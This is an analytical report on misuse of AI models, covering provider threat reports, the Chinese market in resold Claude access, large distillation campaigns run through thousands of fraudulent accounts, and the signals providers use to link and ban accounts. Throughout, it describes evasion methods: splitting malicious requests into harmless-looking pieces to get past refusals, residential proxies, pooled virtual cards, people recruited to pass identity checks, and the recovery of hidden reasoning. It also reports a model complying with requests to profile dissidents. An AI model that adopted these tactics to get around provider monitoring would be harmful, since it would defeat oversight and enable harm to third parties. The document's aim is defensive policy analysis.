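All these reports show that detection sometimes works, but they can't show how often, because the companies write only about misuse they have found and pick the cases they consider notable. WDBO, a radio station, noted that Anthropic published its September report while planning a stock market listing and two days after one of its researchers announced his resignation over safety concerns. A company in that position has reasons to show that it is vigilant and to disclose threats that support its case for stricter rules.

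The September report isn't simply advertising, however. Anthropic admits that Claude complied, across many sessions, with requests from a Chinese security bureau that was profiling dissidents. The report also describes an Iranian malware developer. Claude refused nine in ten of his openly malicious requests, but he had more success after splitting the work into harmless-looking pieces. These admissions make the individual cases more believable, but they also suggest that the report misses people who divide their work more carefully.

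The published cases are few compared with the misuse that a systematic search finds. Anthropic's report describes five biology cases from nine months, but when the company checked 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, it found about 35 separate biological research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some could have had harmful uses. The 35 efforts are also evidence that Anthropic's regional restrictions don't keep everyone out, since the company says researchers connected to such states routinely get around its access controls.

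A larger sample from the same source has the same problem. Anthropic also analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds of them had used AI to write malware, and only 6.5% had used it to move through networks they had already broken into, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Those percentages describe only the hackers Anthropic caught. If its classifiers detect malware more easily than routine network commands, the sample will overstate the proportion of hackers who use AI to write malware.

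Mishcon de Reya adds that sophisticated attackers may avoid Anthropic's monitoring by using another provider or an open model. OpenAI reported some evidence of this in February, when it found that China's covert online operations emphasise Chinese models running on the operators' own computers. If monitoring drives away the most careful attackers, a company's reports will make attackers look less careful than they are.

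### Why Fable and Mythos hardly appear

Anthropic reports that only one case of misuse, a distillation case, involved Fable or Mythos-class models, its most capable. The restrictions on these models may have worked, the models may have been too new to show up in many investigations, or people may have misused them without Anthropic noticing.

For Mythos, which only approved organisations can use, the restrictions are a plausible explanation. A determined Russian-speaking criminal in the September report wanted access to an unreleased Claude model, which Anthropic doesn't name. This person attacked about thirty AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen routes to the model. All of those routes failed, though this is only one attacker.

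Fable is on general sale, so vetting can't explain its absence, but its extra safeguards might, at least for hacking and biology. The Chinese AI company Zhipu tried to extract Fable's hacking skills, gave up, and switched to an older Claude model and an American rival's model because its staff thought those models had weaker safeguards. A researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals spent weeks working with Claude's weakest models because classifiers blocked such work on the stronger ones. Anthropic judged that the weakest models gave mostly clerical help. In both cases the misuse moved to other models, but moving a biologist to a much weaker model still improves safety.

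Anthropic found no propagandists, scammers or surveillance contractors on Fable. Timing and lack of need are more likely reasons than safeguards aimed mainly at hacking and biology. Fable launched in 2026, so it was available for only part of the period, and investigations take time. Someone who wants fifty political posts also has little use for the strongest model on the market.

The report contains about three dozen cases outside the distillation chapter, and the significance of Fable's absence from them depends on its share of Claude's use. As a rough calculation, if Fable accounted for 5% of use over the period, and misusers chose models in the same proportions as everyone else, the chance that none of 36 cases would involve it is 0.95 to the 36th power, or about 16%, so its absence would be unremarkable. At 10% of use, the chance falls to about 2%, and its absence would be quite informative.

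Undetected misuse is the hardest possibility to assess. Anthropic's short-lived retention of business customers' Fable data should have made misuse easier to find than on its other models. But anyone skilled enough to get past Fable's safeguards is probably also good at avoiding attention. The safeguards probably deserve some credit in hacking and biology, while Fable's short time on the market explains much of the rest. A report covering a full year of Fable's availability would be a much better test.

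### Figures that would show whether bans work

The companies could publish most of the missing evidence as statistics, without naming anyone or revealing how they detect misuse. The most useful figures would be these:

- The time from an operation's first harmful request to its detection, and from detection to the ban. A median for each type of misuse would be a good start, along with the slowest tenth of cases, because averages would hide the attackers who lasted a month.
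- The harm done before and after the ban. For hacking, this could be the number of organisations breached. For influence operations, outsiders could check the figure themselves if the company published the ban date, since the posts are public.
- The share of banned operators whom the company finds again within 30 and 90 days, and how long they took to return. The company should also say how confident it is that it can recognise them, since a low return rate might only mean that it can't.
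- The share of planted test accounts that the company catches. Testers could imitate known operations without doing real harm, and the company could report how many it detected and how quickly. Independent testers would make the result more credible.
- An estimate of the misuse it missed, based on comparing two separate sources. Suppose classifiers find 200 malicious accounts, while victims and other companies report 50, of which the classifiers had already found 20. The classifiers caught 40% of the accounts that outsiders knew about. If they catch the same share of all malicious accounts, there are about 500 in total, and 270 of them escaped both sources. If both sources mostly find careless attackers, the true number is higher.
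- The number of confirmed cases on each model, together with that model's share of total use and the dates when it was available. With these figures, outsiders could work out whether Fable's absence from the September report means anything.

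## The market in resold Claude access

Relay services let banned users keep using Claude, but most of their customers are in China, where Anthropic doesn't sell it. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, investigated the trade in May 2026 in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*. Providers measure and charge for a model's use in tokens, which are pieces of text. Relays usually charge 1 yuan, about 14 cents, for tokens that Anthropic sells for a dollar, and Qian puts the discount at 70% to 90%.

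Most customers seem to be ordinary people. Qian lists professors, students, tech workers and hobbyists, many of whom want Claude for programming. They pay through WeChat or Alipay and point their software at the relay instead of Anthropic. The relay uses a server abroad to send each request to Anthropic through one of its own accounts, then returns the answer. Anthropic sees the relay's account and network address but not the customer's.

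Sellers of Claude access make little effort to hide. The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* quotes an occupant of one Beijing office building who says that about six of its 30 or so tenants sell it. Korean columnist 안's *중국의 토큰 그레이마켓...미국AI 정가 10%에 판매* (2026) cites the same report for an estimate of thousands to tens of thousands of sellers, a range too wide to be very useful. 中国新闻周刊's *这门"躺赚"的生意，要凉了？* (2026) quotes advertisements on Chinese video platforms for "pure-blood Claude", a claim that makes sense only if customers suspect other sellers of diluting the product.

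### Who supplies a relay

A relay buys most of what it needs from specialists. Qian describes merchants who register or acquire Claude accounts in bulk, businesses that rent out the foreign phone numbers needed at sign-up or sell overseas payment cards, and technicians who study Anthropic's software for changes in how it detects abuse. The relay pools the accounts, spreads requests across them, replaces the ones Anthropic bans and collects the money. Its customers include individual developers, companies, app makers, and smaller resellers who buy wholesale.

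Hardly anyone runs the whole chain, so a ban damages only one part of it. If Anthropic closes all of a relay's accounts, the merchants still have stock and the customers still want Claude. The relay can restock, or its customers can go to a competitor. They can find one on price-comparison sites, according to extracts from an investigation of the market on the link blog skybrian-links. Qian says a new relay can be running within hours of a ban, and 안 describes businesses that replace banned accounts within 24 hours. Nobody has measured these times systematically. The operator of the virology platform in Anthropic's September report took days to return.

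Better evidence for the division of labour is the list of 26 commercial sponsors that the developer of a widely used relay program publishes. *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region* (Markovic, 2026) reports that 15 of them sell access to models through relays, seven sell connections through household internet addresses, and two sell accounts. These businesses evidently think relay operators are worth advertising to.

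### Where the discount comes from

Free credit is one of the better documented sources of cheap access. Anthropic gives new developer accounts $5 in credit, and account merchants collect these credits in bulk. Okta, which sells login software, investigated two small English-language sellers in July 2026. One openly said that it pooled accounts with cloud sign-up bonuses and charged 5% to 15% of the official price. A configuration mistake exposed its user count of 881. The other had fewer than 1,000 users and attributed its prices to credits meant for startups, but Okta's test didn't confirm where its access came from. Both explanations come from the sellers themselves, and a seller who used stolen cards might well give the same explanation.

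Relays also split subscriptions. A flat monthly fee buys far more use than the same money would at pay-per-token prices, so a relay can divide one $200 plan among many customers. Qian and 안 both describe this practice, and Qian adds that relays resell other people's unused allowances and exploit discounts for companies and universities.

Some resold access also comes from fraud, though its share of the market is unknown. Some abusers buy access with stolen cards. Others pay with a real card, use the tokens and then have the card company reverse the charge. Willison (2026), summarising the same investigation by Matt Lenhard, adds that some resellers pass requests through other companies' unprotected customer-support chatbots, so those companies unknowingly pay for the tokens the resellers' customers use.

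A relay can also cheat its customers by answering with a cheaper model than the one they ordered. Researchers have tested for this, though not with Claude. Inflated token counts are harder to prove. Providers charge much less for text they have recently processed, but a relay that keeps switching accounts loses that discount, so its customers use more paid tokens. Qian couldn't tell how much of the extra consumption was deliberate.

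The last source of income is the customers' conversations, which pass through the relay's servers. Records of a programmer working with Claude include real code, corrections and solutions that worked, all useful for training another model. Several Chinese developers have said publicly that relays use cheap tokens to attract customers and make their profit from the logs. In May, Qian considered systematic sales of these logs unverified. According to 안, Anthropic reported in September that the Chinese AI company SenseTime had bought such records from a data vendor and used them for distillation. 안 discloses working as a sales partner for MiniMax, another company that Anthropic accused.

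The accusation that logs are sold is therefore specific and comes from a company with access to relevant evidence, but it doesn't show how common the practice is or how much sellers earn from it. China's Ministry of State Security evidently takes the possibility seriously, since it warned developers in June about privacy breaches and illicit data trading by relays (Jiang, 2026, *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models*).

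### Splitting a $200 subscription

Suppose a relay buys one $200 subscription whose limits allow $3,000 worth of tokens a month at Anthropic's pay-per-token prices. The $3,000 is an assumption, since the real value depends on the plan's limits and the model. Thirty customers each use $100 worth and pay the relay $14. The relay takes in $420 and has $220 left after paying for the subscription, before it pays for servers and staff.

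Now suppose that Anthropic bans the account partway through the month and doesn't refund the fee. If customers use the same amount every day, the relay needs these prices to recover its $200:

| Days before the ban | Value of tokens used, at official prices | Break-even price, as a share of the official price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | $3,000 | 7% |
| 14 | $1,400 | 14% |
| 7 | $700 | 29% |
| 2 | $200 | 100% |

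At the usual price of 14% of what Anthropic charges, the account has to last two weeks for the relay to break even. If Anthropic bans it after one week, the relay has to double its price to avoid losing money, but the customer would still pay 71% less than Anthropic charges. Anthropic would have to ban accounts within about two days to remove the discount. Even then, some customers would pay the full price or more because they can't legally buy Claude where they live.

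A relay earns only 70 cents from reselling a $5 free credit at the usual price, so any sign-up check that costs more than 70 cents to pass makes the credit unprofitable. The relay pays little or nothing for an account funded by a stolen card, so a quick ban mainly deprives it of future sales.

### What customers actually receive

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, investigated whether relays supply the models they advertise. The team, mostly at the CISPA research centre in Germany, started with papers from two 2024 conferences. Of 92 projects that used language models through an API, 21 had used at least one relay. The team then searched public code more widely and found 17 relay services, used in 187 papers.

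The researchers then tested three of the 17 services. Each offered eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, which made 24 endpoints, or addresses for a particular model on a particular service. They sent each endpoint a set of chosen questions and compared its answers with the "fingerprints" of known models. Eleven endpoints failed this test, and another three differed substantially from the official version.

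The most alarming result was that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of medical questions correctly through the official service but only about 37% through the relays. All three relays did about equally badly, so they might have shared a supplier.

Zhang and colleagues say that a fingerprint is evidence that a relay swapped the model, but not proof. Other writers have described the study less carefully. SOCRadar's *Dark Token Economy* says that relays swap models "in nearly half of calls", apparently confusing calls with endpoints, and Qian and 安 describe all 17 services as audited. The test didn't include Claude, so the evidence that relays swap Claude models is mostly customers' complaints that the answers seem dumber than they should. It would be surprising, though, if relays cheated only on other companies' models.

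Much of the harm from this deception falls on honest users. Most of the researchers who wrote the papers worked in places such as China where the official services restrict access, and their published results may describe a different model from the one they named. On safety tests, some relay endpoints scored almost twice as high for harmfulness as the official model and others scored lower, so even research on refusals may be wrong. The deception also hurts misusers, because an attacker who pays for Claude and receives a weaker model loses some of the capability that a ban was meant to take away.

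### How many relays there are

In September 2026 the security company Team Cymru reported finding 10,867 relays in eight days of internet scans, and the count later passed 80,000. This is a count of servers and doesn't show how many sellers or Claude accounts are involved, because one seller may run hundreds of servers and a group of friends may run one for themselves. Cimpanu (2026), in *Network of 10,000 AI servers masks Chinese malicious activity*, notes that companies also use this type of software legitimately to reduce their token costs. Team Cymru examined a sample of 100 servers and found that they mostly carried traffic from China to Western AI services.

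Team Cymru's count probably also misses many relays, because it seems to cover one part of the market thoroughly and another hardly at all. All but 58 of the first 10,867 relays ran one of two programs by the same developer. But 11 of the 17 services that Zhang and colleagues identified were built on a different family of programs, which Willison names as the most common in Lenhard's investigation.

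Its traffic data shows one cluster in which more than 4,000 internet addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to 304 relays, about 13 addresses per relay. Seventeen relays sent data directly to Anthropic, uploading 58 times as much as they downloaded. Markovic reports that this could be consistent with large-scale automated querying, but that the researchers couldn't read the contents. Ordinary programming could produce a similar imbalance, because a coding assistant sends files and earlier conversation back to the model with each new request.

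The relays were spread over 457 networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11% of the relays, so no single company could shut down the market. The relays' shared software looks like a better target, since a program used by thousands of relays may leave recognisable traces in their requests. Taking the software offline wouldn't work, because users have already made more than 8,000 copies of the project.

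### What makes an account expensive

Twitter provides the best-known evidence of what mass bans do to account sellers. For *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013), Kurt Thomas and colleagues bought accounts from 27 merchants over ten months, at a median price of four cents. They used the purchases to build a detector, and Twitter disabled 95% of the several million accounts the detector found. When the researchers immediately ordered more, 90% of the new accounts arrived already suspended. Two weeks later, as merchants restocked, the figure had fallen to 54%.

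Anthropic could copy the method by buying relay access and sending requests it would recognise on arrival. Each purchase would reveal at least one account in the relay's pool and perhaps others from the same merchant. Anthropic would have to keep buying, as with Twitter.

Phone checks have a more uneven effect. Researchers at Cambridge publish a daily index of what it costs to get a fake account past a text-message check on hundreds of platforms. In the year to July 2025, the average price was $4.93 with a Japanese number, $0.26 with an American one and $0.08 with a Russian one. A relay earns 70 cents from a free Claude credit, so the Japanese price would make the business unprofitable, but the other two wouldn't. A phone check is therefore only as strong as the cheapest numbers the provider accepts, and rejecting a whole country's numbers excludes its honest users.

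Payment checks could do more to stop split subscriptions, because every paid account needs a card. But relays and their suppliers can use cards funded with cryptocurrency. China Money Network's *The Interplay Between AI, Crypto, and Illicit Transactions Revealed* (2026) summarises an investigation by The Economist, which found card companies that didn't ask for identity information, some of which advertised this. Other card companies cap payments to certain vendors. Anthropic could refuse cards from the worst issuers, but this would inconvenience some people in countries with unstable currencies who use such cards for everyday purchases.

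Okta recommends requiring passkeys, which are login credentials tied to a device, and says it hasn't seen them used in any sign-up fraud it tracks. But Okta sells passkey technology, and fraudsters have little reason to attack a check that few services require. It concedes that a passkey won't stop a determined human. Okta also suggests replacing permanent API keys with ones that expire. This would make stolen keys less valuable but wouldn't do much against a relay, whose operator controls the account and can request new keys.

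An identity check probably adds the most to the price of a single account. The closest available figure comes from Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project that verifies people by scanning their irises. Black-market sellers charged under $30 for a verified scan, according to Qian. At that price, farming accounts for $5 credits would not be worthwhile. But for a $200 subscription, an extra $30 raises the break-even price only from 14% to 16% of the official price if the account lasts two weeks, while catching the account after one week instead of two doubles the break-even price.

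Fast detection therefore matters more than a tougher sign-up against relays that use paid subscriptions. Okta reports that Anthropic built a system to detect account abuse in Asian time zones, then planned to remove it because the company had developed other methods. Such a system could flag legitimate users, since most people in those time zones are not running relays.

### People who pass identity checks for others

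Relay suppliers can try to fool an identity check with forged documents and synthetic faces, or find a real person to take it. Qian reports that agents travel to poorer countries in Africa and Latin America and recruit people to complete the verification. Qian relied on informal conversations and desk research, so the scale of this practice is unknown. Sellers in the earlier Worldcoin trade similarly obtained scans from people in Cambodia and Kenya.

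Better software can't stop a recruited person from passing the check, because the document is genuine, the face matches it, and the person is alive and in front of the camera. The only sign of a problem is that the person doesn't use the account afterwards. A provider could repeat the selfie at random times, but the supplier could pay the same person again, and honest users would have to put up with the repeated checks.

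The recruits take on risks that a small payment is unlikely to cover. If someone uses the account for a crime, the investigation leads to the recruit first. Criminals can also reuse the recruits' documents and face scans to open bank accounts or create deepfakes, and people can't replace their faces. Qian argues that stricter identity checks by AI companies create demand for this trade. That seems right, although banks and cryptocurrency companies created much of that demand first. A provider that limits identity checks to its riskiest capabilities would at least give suppliers fewer reasons to recruit people.

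### Whom higher prices deter

Higher prices should drive away casual buyers, since many of them have a decent alternative. *Why are the tokens so cheap in China?*, a LessWrong forum post, lists Claude Opus 4.8 at $7.50 per million output tokens from reputable relays, compared with $4.20 for GLM-5.2, a Chinese model. If the relay price doubled, Claude would cost more than three times as much as GLM, and many students and hobbyists would presumably switch.

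Serious attackers are much less sensitive to price. A group that has stolen millions of payment card records won't give up over a $30 identity or even a $200 subscription. It may not want to use a relay anyway, because the relay's operator can read everything customers send. Intezer's *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* describes a middleman who instead funds an ordinary account for the attacker, taking cryptocurrency without checking identity. If the provider bans the account, the attacker can cheaply replace it, and the provider has no real name to pursue.

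Price matters more to misusers who need large volumes, such as spammers and companies engaged in distillation, because they pay it again for every account. But a well-funded AI company may consider even Claude's full price cheap. Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) found that payments from suspected Chinese-linked cryptocurrency wallets rise in the days after American companies release new models. Chainalysis sells tools for tracing such payments and acknowledges that its data can't confirm the cause. The pattern fits buyers who care about getting the newest model quickly, but hobbyists' curiosity about new models could also explain it.

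Driving away casual buyers could still help Anthropic catch the dangerous ones. When an attacker shares a relay account with thirty programmers, the programmers' requests help hide the attacker's. If most of the programmers leave, the attacker's requests make up a larger share of the account's traffic, and a pattern of misuse should be easier to recognise.

### Legal action against resellers

A court can take a reseller's money or property, whereas a ban removes some of its accounts. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, Dagher and Xiao, 2026) argues that the resellers are breaking the law and that the US government already has the tools to pursue them. The US Commerce Department introduced a further rule in November 2026, during what The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes as a clampdown on tactics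 Chinese AI developers have long relied on.

A private lawsuit can succeed against companies that use fake accounts, but it would be harder to use against resellers of Claude access. In a recent American case, LinkedIn sued two software companies and their chief executives, accusing them of using millions of fake accounts to collect its users' data. About a year later, Cimpanu reports, a California court ordered the companies to stop. LinkedIn knew whom it was suing, but Zhang and colleagues found that individuals with no transparent identity ran 15 of the 17 relays they identified. Many sellers are also in China, where an American judgment is hard to enforce.

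The resellers' suppliers are easier to reach, because many relays depend on American hosting, cloud and payment companies. Okta reported one of the small sellers to Cloudflare, which helps websites deliver pages and hide their servers. Cloudflare placed a phishing warning in front of the seller's main site, but as of mid-July it had declined to act against a second domain the seller used. A court order or government sanctions could force companies to act when a complaint doesn't, but with 457 networks hosting relays, many sellers could move to another network.

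China could do the most, because it has jurisdiction over the sellers and can readily find them. Relays commonly take WeChat and Alipay payments, which Chinese investigators can trace to real people, though 40 of the 100 relays in Chainalysis' survey accepted cryptocurrency. Chinese rules already prohibit unregistered AI services, but Qian writes that small operators generally escape punishment and that the risk grows with the size of the business. This gives sellers a reason to stay small. The government has so far had little reason to stop its own developers from getting American models at a discount, but its concern about Chinese data leaking through relays may eventually give it one.

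## Distillation campaigns spread over thousands of accounts

Some relay customers are AI companies that want Claude's answers as training data. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect those answers in more than 16 million exchanges, each a request and its answer. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. One relay network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

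Distillation is an ordinary technique. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, describes it as a cheap way to transfer skills from a large "teacher" model to a smaller "student". Anthropic objects to competitors doing this covertly with Claude, and argues that it is also a safety problem because Claude's safeguards don't carry over to the student. In its experiments, Anthropic found that distillation can help a model develop dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges contain little about either.

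The accusations grew over the summer. Freifeld (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* that Anthropic wrote to US senators accusing Alibaba of making more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. In its September threat report, Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July. The two periods overlap, so the totals can't be added. The letter's figures average about 640,000 exchanges a day. If that count was complete, Alibaba must have averaged more than 2 million a day over the next eight weeks. Either the campaign more than tripled after Anthropic had identified it, or Anthropic had initially missed most of it.

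### How strong the evidence is

Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters, and it had not responded to the state newspaper Global Times when Chen and Zhang (2026) published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. They quoted a former dean of a research institute at SenseTime, who called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic accused SenseTime too, in September.

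The Chinese government has replied more fully than the companies. In July, American officials accused Moonshot of building its Kimi K3 model by distilling American ones. China's Ministry of Commerce responded that the US had no evidence and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). In September the ministry called distillation a neutral, common practice and threatened countermeasures (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Some AI researchers also pointed to the lack of evidence about Kimi K3 (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*).

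The fraudulent accounts break Anthropic's rules however the answers are used, so the argument that everybody distils doesn't justify them. The complaint about evidence is stronger, because outsiders can't examine the logs behind Anthropic's attributions, though the company has published totals and described its methods.

Three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, backed the accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), where they named six companies, including all four discussed so far. Some of the details are puzzling, though. The agencies list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release it until September 2025. They also wrote that Moonshot had used a significant amount of Claude Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3, whereas Anthropic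 mentions only Opus in its description of the Moonshot campaign.

Anthropic's totals are probably about right, since it can count its own traffic. It is less certain which company was behind each account, and even less certain how much of the resulting models' ability came from Claude.

### Why a cap on each account doesn't work

The February campaigns averaged about 670 exchanges per account, and Alibaba's averaged about 1,150 up to 5 June. Someone who asks Claude 20 questions every working day reaches 670 in about seven weeks. A programmer using a coding agent may reach that number in a day or two, because the agent sends a new request for each step of its work.

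Daily averages make the accounts look even more ordinary:

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Exchanges per account per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, disclosed in February | 16 million | 24,000 | Not given | Unknown |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 45 | 26 |
| Alibaba on its busiest day | 3 million | 3,500 | 1 | 860 |
| Moonshot, one ten-day period | 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | 6 |
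| Xiaomi, March and April | 400,000 | 1,500 | 20 | 13 |

The averages understate how heavily some accounts were used, because not every account was active for the whole period. If each of Alibaba's 25,000 accounts lasted only a week before Anthropic banned it, each would have made about 165 exchanges a day, which is still normal for a programmer using a coding agent.

A campaign's limit is the cap per account multiplied by the number of accounts. Under a cap of 100 exchanges a day, Alibaba would have needed 6,400 working accounts to make 640,000 exchanges a day. If Anthropic halved the cap, Alibaba would need another 6,400. Suppose that accounts cost $1 each and a typical exchange uses five cents' worth of tokens at official prices. The extra accounts would cost $6,400, compared with $1.4 million for the campaign's tokens. Replacing them every week would still add only about 3% to the bill.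 The lower cap would also interrupt many honest programmers, who would reach it before midday.

Toner (2026) warned in testimony to the US Senate that some ways of preventing distillation could make American companies less competitive. A cap this tight could have that effect.

A cap on each person would be much harder to get around, but Anthropic would have to verify the identity behind every account and recognise the same person when they opened another. Alibaba would then need 6,400 people instead of 6,400 email addresses. At $30 per person, roughly what a verified Worldcoin scan cost on the black market, recruiting them would cost $192,000. A large company could afford this, but recruiting thousands of people and replacing them after bans would take time. All of Anthropic's other customers would also have to go through an identity check.

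Anthropic could instead cap each source of payment, but it would need to know which cards draw on the same money. One of Alibaba's two main pools of accounts paid with virtual cards. One funder can hold many virtual card numbers, and the card issuer may know they belong together, but the AI company usually doesn't. Stolen cards and API keys are a bigger problem, because the cap would apply to the victim. A business with a thousand programmers on one invoice would also need an exemption, which distillers would then try to obtain.

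Both kinds of cap also rely only on one company's records. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, Chinese developers spread their requests over several providers and automatically switch to another route when one is blocked.

The agencies recommend watching for accounts that use far more than their subscription price would suggest, or that run at their maximum as soon as they open. Those signs might have exposed Alibaba's accounts on the busiest day, but not Moonshot's, at six requests a day per account. A rate limit still has some value against a careful distiller because it forces them to run more accounts, and each additional account could reveal a connection to the others.

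### How a provider finds linked accounts

Payment and network details are the most obvious links between accounts. Anthropic found DeepSeek accounts that shared payment methods, and it compared internet addresses across all three campaigns. Alibaba combined its pool of virtual cards with disposable email addresses and residential proxies, which send traffic through household internet connections, so that each account would look like a separate customer.

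Timing is harder to disguise. DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronised traffic, which Anthropic interpreted as load balancing, where software divides one stream of work among many accounts. Independent customers start work, take breaks and go on holiday at different times, so hundreds of accounts whose traffic rises and falls together probably have one operator.

The content of requests can also show that accounts are connected. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its reasoning. One such request is unremarkable, but Anthropic saw similar prompts tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts. Alibaba's software added the same instruction to every request, to make Claude write out its reasoning before answering.

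The release of a new model can help reveal which accounts are coordinated. When Anthropic released one during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Many individual customers try a new model on its first day, but a large group of accounts that switches at the same time is probably following one decision.

These signals are much stronger together than separately. In a made-up example, one account in a thousand belongs to a campaign, and campaign accounts are 20 times as likely as honest ones to share a suspicious payment detail, 10 times as likely to show synchronised timing and 50 times as likely to use a repeated prompt. An account with only the repeated prompt has about a 5% chance of belonging to the campaign. If the signals are independent, the ratios multiply to 10,000, and an account with all three has a 91% chance.

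Linking accounts to one another doesn't reveal who controls them. To identify the operators, Anthropic relied partly on request metadata, the technical information sent with a request. It says the metadata led to specific DeepSeek researchers and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also compared the timing of MiniMax's campaign with MiniMax's public product plans. Other companies had sometimes seen the same actors on their own services.

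### Mixing in ordinary customers

The relay network with more than 20,000 accounts mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, which weakens every signal of distillation. A shared payment method shows that two accounts belong to the same relay, but not that either is distilling. Programmers among the customers work irregular hours and send varied requests, making synchronised timing and repeated prompts harder to detect. Hobbyists are also keen to try new models, so a sudden switch to one is weaker evidence of distillation.

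Suppose that mixing cuts the three ratios in the made-up example from 20, 10 and 50 to 5, 3 and 10. Their product is then only 150, and an account with all three signals has a 13% chance of belonging to the campaign. If Anthropic banned such accounts for distillation, about seven in eight bans would be mistaken.

Anthropic could still ban the accounts for unauthorised resale if it could show that they belonged to a relay. But banning all 20,000 would also cut off many people who weren't distilling. If each account served ten programmers, 200,000 people would lose access. Most would presumably be using Claude from a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it, so they would have little basis for complaint. Owners of stolen API keys would have a stronger case, because the ban might stop their own software from working.

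Anthropic says that Moonshot went further than mixing and secretly forwarded its own customers' requests to Claude, showed them Claude's answers as Kimi's, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. The same requests were therefore both ordinary traffic and distillation traffic. Real people had written them for their own purposes, so there was no reason for them to share a template. The customers did not know that their data was going to Anthropic. One was an engineer whose requests contained live passwords from several large Chinese companies.

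Some honest customers of Anthropic resemble distillers. A company that uses Claude to sort invoices may send the same instructions tens of thousands of times. A household may share an internet address with a residential proxy. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that every common method of collecting a model's reasoning also has harmless uses. If 5% of the accounts in a suspected network of 20,000 had been included by mistake, banning the whole network would shut out 1,000 honest customers.

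Anthropic can ask suspicious accounts to verify their identity, and it bans those that fail. For uncertain cases this is better than an immediate ban, since most honest customers can pass. The NSA, CISA and FBI suggest another option, subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. That seems worse for anyone wrongly suspected, who would get poorer answers and, unlike a banned customer, wouldn't know to appeal. The agencies also report that distillers already run quality checks to detect such countermeasures.

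### Why misuse in small amounts is harder to catch

Defenders have a relatively good chance against distillation because it takes so many exchanges. Even the preparation can be conspicuous. One developer sent over 12,000 requests, each using a different technique, to find out which would make Claude reveal its reasoning. Most failed, and the developer used the successful ones in a larger campaign. Large campaigns also take time, which gives the provider a chance to intervene before the distiller has everything it wants. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training.

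But a campaign can continue after it is detected. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second pool. DeepSeek's exchanges rose from 150,000 in the February disclosure to over 12.1 million in 14 days of July, though Anthropic may also have become better at finding them. Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind the accounts so that it can act against all of them together, but it would have to find both pools for this to work against Alibaba.

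Distillers could also make themselves harder to detect by collecting fewer exchanges. Anthropic found that distillation can considerably improve a model with fewer than these campaigns collected. Anthropic has also tried to make each exchange less useful to distillers by having Claude summarise its reasoning instead of showing it in full, but Moonshot and DeepSeek found a way to recover the full reasoning. Anthropic says it is introducing new defences.

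Someone who needs only 40 answers, for example to get past a few difficult steps in making a weapon, is much harder to detect. If monitoring flags one in every 10,000 harmful exchanges, a distillation campaign of 16 million exchanges would produce about 1,600 detections, which is plenty to start an investigation. The chance of detecting the person with 40 questions even once would be 0.4%. For a 50% chance, monitoring would need to flag about one in every 58 harmful exchanges.

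Tools for linking accounts hardly help against someone who sends 40 requests, because there is no synchronised traffic or set of mass-produced prompts to detect. No plausible rate limit would stop so few requests either. Banning the person afterwards doesn't take back the answers, whereas a distiller who loses access halfway through gets only half the data.

The provider's main advantage against such a person is that their individual requests may look dangerous, unlike most distillation requests. Classifiers that read each exchange therefore matter much more here than analysing account patterns. For example, a single blocked request about the chikungunya virus led Anthropic to the covert platform for virologists. But if the person can split the work into 40 harmless-looking questions and ask them from several accounts, neither method is likely to catch them.

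## Access through cloud platforms and other intermediaries

Many people use AI models through companies that didn't make them. Unlike relay services, these intermediaries have permission to pass on access, but they also separate the user's identity from the evidence of what they are doing.

Suppose a lawyer uses an application that checks contracts. The small software company that makes it gets Claude Fable 5.1 from Amazon Bedrock, a service through which Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers models from many developers. The lawyer logs in with her work email and pays by card, so the software company knows who she is. It can also read her contracts, keep its own logs and close her account.

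The company's server sends her request to Bedrock under the company's AWS account. AWS can identify the software company, but not the lawyer unless her name appears in the text. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps all requests to Fable 5 and 5.1, and the answers, for up to 30 days. It scans them automatically, and its staff may read the ones that classifiers flag. If AWS suspects a violation, it can email the software company for an explanation. It can suspend a company that breaks the rules or doesn't reply. The lawyer has no AWS account to ban, so a suspension would cut off all of the application's other users too.

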